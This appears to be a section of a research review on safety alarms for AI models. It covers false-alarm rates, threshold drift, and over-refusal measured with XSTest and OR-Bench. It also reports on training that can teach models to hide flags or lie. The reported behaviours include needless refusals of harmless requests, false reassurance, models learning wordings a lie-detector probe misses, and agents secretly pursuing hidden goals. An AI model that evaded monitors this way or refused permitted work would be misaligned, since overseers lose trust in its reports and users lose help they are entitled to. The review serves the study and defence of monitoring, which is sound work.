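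Waiting until an agent finishes doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a medical record to a stranger. Some other harm can be repaired, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an agent has to clean up after harm on a computer. They had the agent propose several recovery plans and ranked them with a model trained on what people value in a recovery. Human judges preferred the results to those of an agent without the ranking.

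## How costly are false alarms, and can the flags be trusted?

Most responses that an alarm checks in ordinary use are harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. A person or program has to deal with each false flag.

### One million responses

Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses, 1,000 of which would turn harmful, and an alarm flags 60% of those before the onset.

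| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 49,950 | 1 in 84 |
| 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 3 in 8 |

In general, if a share *b* of responses would turn harmful, the alarm flags a share *s* of those, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then

share of flags that are correct = *sb* / ( *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*) ).

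Catching every harmful response at a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 1 in 51. Lowering the false-alarm rate would raise it much more.

This problem doesn't show up on a balanced test set. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, the same alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 600 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 92% of its flags would be correct. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity, reports a test with 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones. One version of its detector caught 94.4% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones, so 98.4% of its flags were correct. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would mean that only 1 flag in 158 was correct. The harmless requests in that test resembled attacks, so the detector would probably wrongly flag a smaller share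 of ordinary ones.

Stefan Axelsson warned about this effect in computer security in 2000, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a more recent case, in which a detector for malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later worked out that the reason was the rarity of real attacks.

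Some guardrails have low false-alarm rates on test prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. But a guardrail can get a low rate by flagging very little. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives this explanation for two detectors that flagged one and three of 1,805 harmless prompts, respectively.

Verifying a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% also takes many harmless tasks. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless tasks, the chance that more than a share α of new harmless tasks will exceed it is (1 − α)ᵐ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that an operator needs at least 59 tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The operator has to count whole tasks rather than individual checks, because a 5%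 false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks.

How much a false flag matters depends on what it triggers. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from a million responses takes 1,685 hours at a 5% false-alarm rate and 53 hours at 0.1%. A second automatic check takes less human time. If it clears 98% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, 540 correct and 999 false flags remain at the 5% rate, so 35% of the remaining flags are correct. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

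When false flags stop tasks, an agent completes fewer safe ones. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent acting in a physical setting completed 61.9% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, 59.2% with a guardrail that had a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and 45.2% with one that had a rate of 26.8%. Checks on the agent's detailed plan raised more false alarms than checks at an earlier stage, perhaps because verbs in a plan look more dangerous out of context.

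### When the text changes

An operator has to set a detector's threshold on some sample of harmless text, but users may write quite differently. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for prompts meant to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless messages from real chatbot users. A detector called MTK flagged 11.6% of the messages when monitoring Llama-3 and 27.2% when monitoring Mistral. On a second collection of real messages, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model had false-alarm rates above 5%.

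Resetting the thresholds on real messages brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. It caught 11.4% of one kind, although its AUROC for that kind was 0.94. The scores for those attacks were bunched just below the threshold, and allowing a false-alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% would have caught all of the attacks. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector that used the model's internal state caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

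Other monitors have the same problem. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on AI agents, but the rates in testing were 18.7% and 20.0%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a threshold that raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new kinds of task, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports that, in models that read images as well as text, thresholds set on one dataset gave false-alarm rates of up to 79% on another, against a target of 5%. Some thresholds still worked well on the new dataset, but an operator couldn't have told in advance which ones would.

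A threshold can also turn out to be too strict, which may have happened when De Negri and colleagues ran their loop detectors on new kinds of prompts.

Results across languages are mixed. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) added examples in one language with little training data to a harm classifier, then tested it on that language and others. The F1 score for Gemma was 0.91 in both cases, but for Llama it fell from 0.80 on the added language to 0.63 on the others.

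An operator therefore needs recent harmless text from its own users to set a threshold, and should recheck the false-alarm rate whenever the model, the users or their languages change.

### Refusing harmless requests

When the flag is a refusal, a false alarm is an over-refusal. The two usual tests are XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, along with unsafe counterparts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of killing a process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, including a harder subset of 1,319, plus a set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

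Researchers need to measure needless refusals separately from harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier will miss them, because a refusal contains nothing unsafe and the classifier correctly labels it safe.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both on 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe replies to toxic requests |
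|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). A model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily safe, and Qwen did well on both. Still, making a given model stricter can lead to more needless refusals. Lowering the threshold on Jain and colleagues' refusal token, for instance, increased both correct and needless refusals. The 21 models are older and mostly small, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones.

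Needless refusals also affect some users more than others. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who had simply written about being proud to be Jewish.

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to train on harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, as Jain and colleagues did with contrast examples. Developers can also penalise needless refusals during reinforcement learning, though the penalty in InvThink made only a small difference. Training on similar but harmless cases seems to help more because it teaches the model to tell the two apart.

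*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes safe completions, a training method in which the grader scores the model's answer rather than the user's request. Unsafe content lowers the reward in proportion to its severity, and the model earns reward for helping directly or offering a safe alternative. Suppose someone asks which sleeping tablets are dangerous with a sedative. The person may be caring for a parent or may want to hurt someone, and a model trained to judge the request has to infer the intent before it answers or refuses. A model trained on safe completions could explain that the combination can slow breathing and recommend a pharmacist, while leaving out details that would mainly help someone cause harm.

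OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful. Its remaining failures were also less severe. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI found similar benefits in controlled experiments. In the more cautious approach of *ALTSTEER* (2026), the model still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

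Judging the answer also suits the son's original question, because the request is innocent and only the answer is dangerous, but the grader would still have to recognise that the two drugs are dangerous together. If a false flag leads to a more careful answer instead of a refusal, the user loses much less.

### After the flag

A warning doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response is safe. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a model on places with real US National Weather Service alerts, without showing it the alerts. The model gave false reassurance, such as describing calm conditions, in 26 of 69 cases. When instructed to disclose that it couldn't see the alerts, it did so in 31 of 69, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 12 of those 69 responses contained the disclosure, so the result mainly shows that instructing a model to warn is unreliable.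 In another version, the model answered every case by asking what the user was preparing for, which avoided false reassurance but gave no guidance about the location.

Reasoning models can also reach the right verdict and then give an answer that contradicts it. The scoring scheme in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has a category for responses whose reasoning concludes that the model should refuse but whose answer is still unsafe. Li and Gu's untrained Qwen3-4B made a similar error on incomplete questions, noting that a fact was missing and then making one up.

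A researcher could test whether a flag causes safer behaviour by taking prefixes where the model raises one and generating rollouts with the flag kept and with it blocked. Comparing flagged responses with unflagged ones wouldn't show this, because the flagged ones were riskier to begin with. Xhonneux and colleagues' red flag token isn't meant to change what follows, so all of its benefit has to come from the operator's software. Zhu and colleagues' safety markers in the chain of thought seemed to make answers safer, but the evidence comes from comparing separately trained models.

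People may learn to ignore a model's flags if the flags keep proving unfounded. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes this as alarm fatigue and suggests showing disclaimers only when error rates are particularly high. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) adds that users may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. Both papers draw on research into other kinds of warning, and there is little direct evidence on how people respond to a model's flags day after day.

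The base rate makes fatigue likely, though. If 1 flag in 84 is correct, a reviewer who checks 20 flags has a 79% chance of seeing only false alarms. Ignoring the next flag would then seem reasonable. A stricter threshold can prevent more harm, even though it catches fewer harmful responses, if reviewers act on more of its flags. Suppose a loose threshold catches 600 harmful responses but reviewers act on only 30% of the flags, while a strict one catches 400 and they act on 90%. The loose threshold prevents 180 harmful responses and the strict one prevents 360.

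### Does training teach a model to stay silent?

If a developer uses flags as evidence against the model, the model may learn to stop flagging. Suppose a harmful response loses 1 point whenever the grader notices the harm, and the grader notices it in every flagged response but in only half of the unflagged ones. A harmful response then loses 1 point on average with a flag and 0.5 without. The model would score best by not writing harmful responses, but dropping the flag may be easier to learn. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis about admissions of uncertainty, comparing the model to a child who learns to sound sure after being criticized for admitting doubt.

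Training can penalize admissions of failure even if nobody intends it to. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on arithmetic puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. The models had first learned from examples to admit failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct solutions. When an attempt fails, this kind of training makes every token in the response less likely, including the admission at the end. In all 517 groups of responses where the researchers could check this, the effect worked against admitting failure.

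After reinforcement learning, the models still admitted an average of 62.8% of their failures across 20 training runs, compared with 67.7% before. But individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters only the rounding, moved the admission rate between 18.6% and 84.8%. A developer who tested only one run could therefore badly misjudge the next.

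Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied an explicit penalty. They gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that a probe caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. If the probe catches a share *d* of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*,

which is less than 1 once *d* is above one third. Honesty should therefore pay with even a mediocre probe. Yet with one form of reinforcement learning, models trained against a probe that caught less than about 70% of lies ended up lying in over 85% of their answers. The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught, whereas the models had found wordings that the probe missed. In one run with almost no limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, every answer began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The model had learned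 to write a caution that warned of nothing.

The same training produced honest models when the probe was more sensitive, or when there was a stronger KL penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. Direct preference optimization, where the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and can't try out new lies, kept the rate of lying below 25% for realistic probes. A penalty based on a detector can therefore work, but the developer needs a separate monitor, not used in training, to check whether it has.

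### Keeping flags out of the penalty

The usual reply to the argument about silence is that a developer can reward flags separately, as OpenAI does with confessions, or leave them out of the reward. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives some reason to expect this to help. The researchers pressured models to lie, then removed the pressure and asked whether the previous answer had been a lie. The models' replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

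Leaving the flag out of the reward has had mixed results. When Feng and colleagues didn't penalize the admission for a failed attempt, the admission rate rose by 19 percentage points in three pairs of runs. Larger comparisons didn't show that this made the runs more consistent. Directly rewarding admissions made them more frequent, but only while the model still sometimes produced one, because reinforcement learning can't reward something that never happens. A developer should therefore start rewarding a flag before it disappears.

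A KL penalty on failed attempts, which kept the model close to its starting point, worked better for consistency. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it cut the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs from 0.19 to 0.09, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

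In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) collected about 400 pairs of example tasks for each model, inserted a call to a reporting tool wherever the agent secretly worked towards a hidden goal, and fine-tuned the agents on the result. In 15 new environments, the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 achieved the hidden goal undetected fell from 56% to 6%. False alarms on honest tasks were close to zero. The agents also reported some misbehaviour that nobody had instructed them to commit.

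These reports come as the agent misbehaves, so they aren't always early warnings. They also became less frequent when the instructions presented the hidden goal as routine work. This framing had less effect on a separate monitor, and combining the monitor with the agent's own reports caught the most misbehaviour. Lee and colleagues expect the reporting habit to be hard to suppress, but their attacks used only the agent's instructions. Further training that penalises reported misbehaviour would be a harder test.

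The same concern applies to a written chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training directly on the reasoning text may make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. For a warning token, it is probably safest to reward the accuracy of its probability, for example with the Brier score, and never to lower the answer's reward because the token appeared. Developers should measure the flag again after every round of training, over several runs if possible.

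### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report the following results together. The figures are invented and assume a million responses, 1,000 of which would turn harmful without the alarm.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Lead | The median early alarm comes 40 tokens before the onset |
| Misses | Of the 1,000 harmful responses, 250 get a flag only after the onset and 150 get none |
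| False alarms | 999 harmless responses from real users get a flag |
| Outcome after the flag | The software redraws all flagged responses. Of the 600 flagged early, 150 still end in harm, and 30 of the 999 harmless ones become refusals |

This alarm catches 60% of harmful responses early but prevents only 45% of them from starting, because some of the redrawn answers are harmful too. Users also lose 30 good answers, and an AUROC would show none of these figures.

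An evaluation should break down misses by type of harm, since Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors that did well on average but missed almost all cases of one type. It should also report the false-alarm rate on real messages at the chosen threshold, which may differ greatly from the false-alarm budget used to set that threshold. DreamGuard's evaluation comes closest to this standard among the systems described so far. It covers lead, misses and false alarms, and includes a live test of what happened when the guardrail intervened, but its false-alarm rates come from benchmark tasks, not ordinary use.
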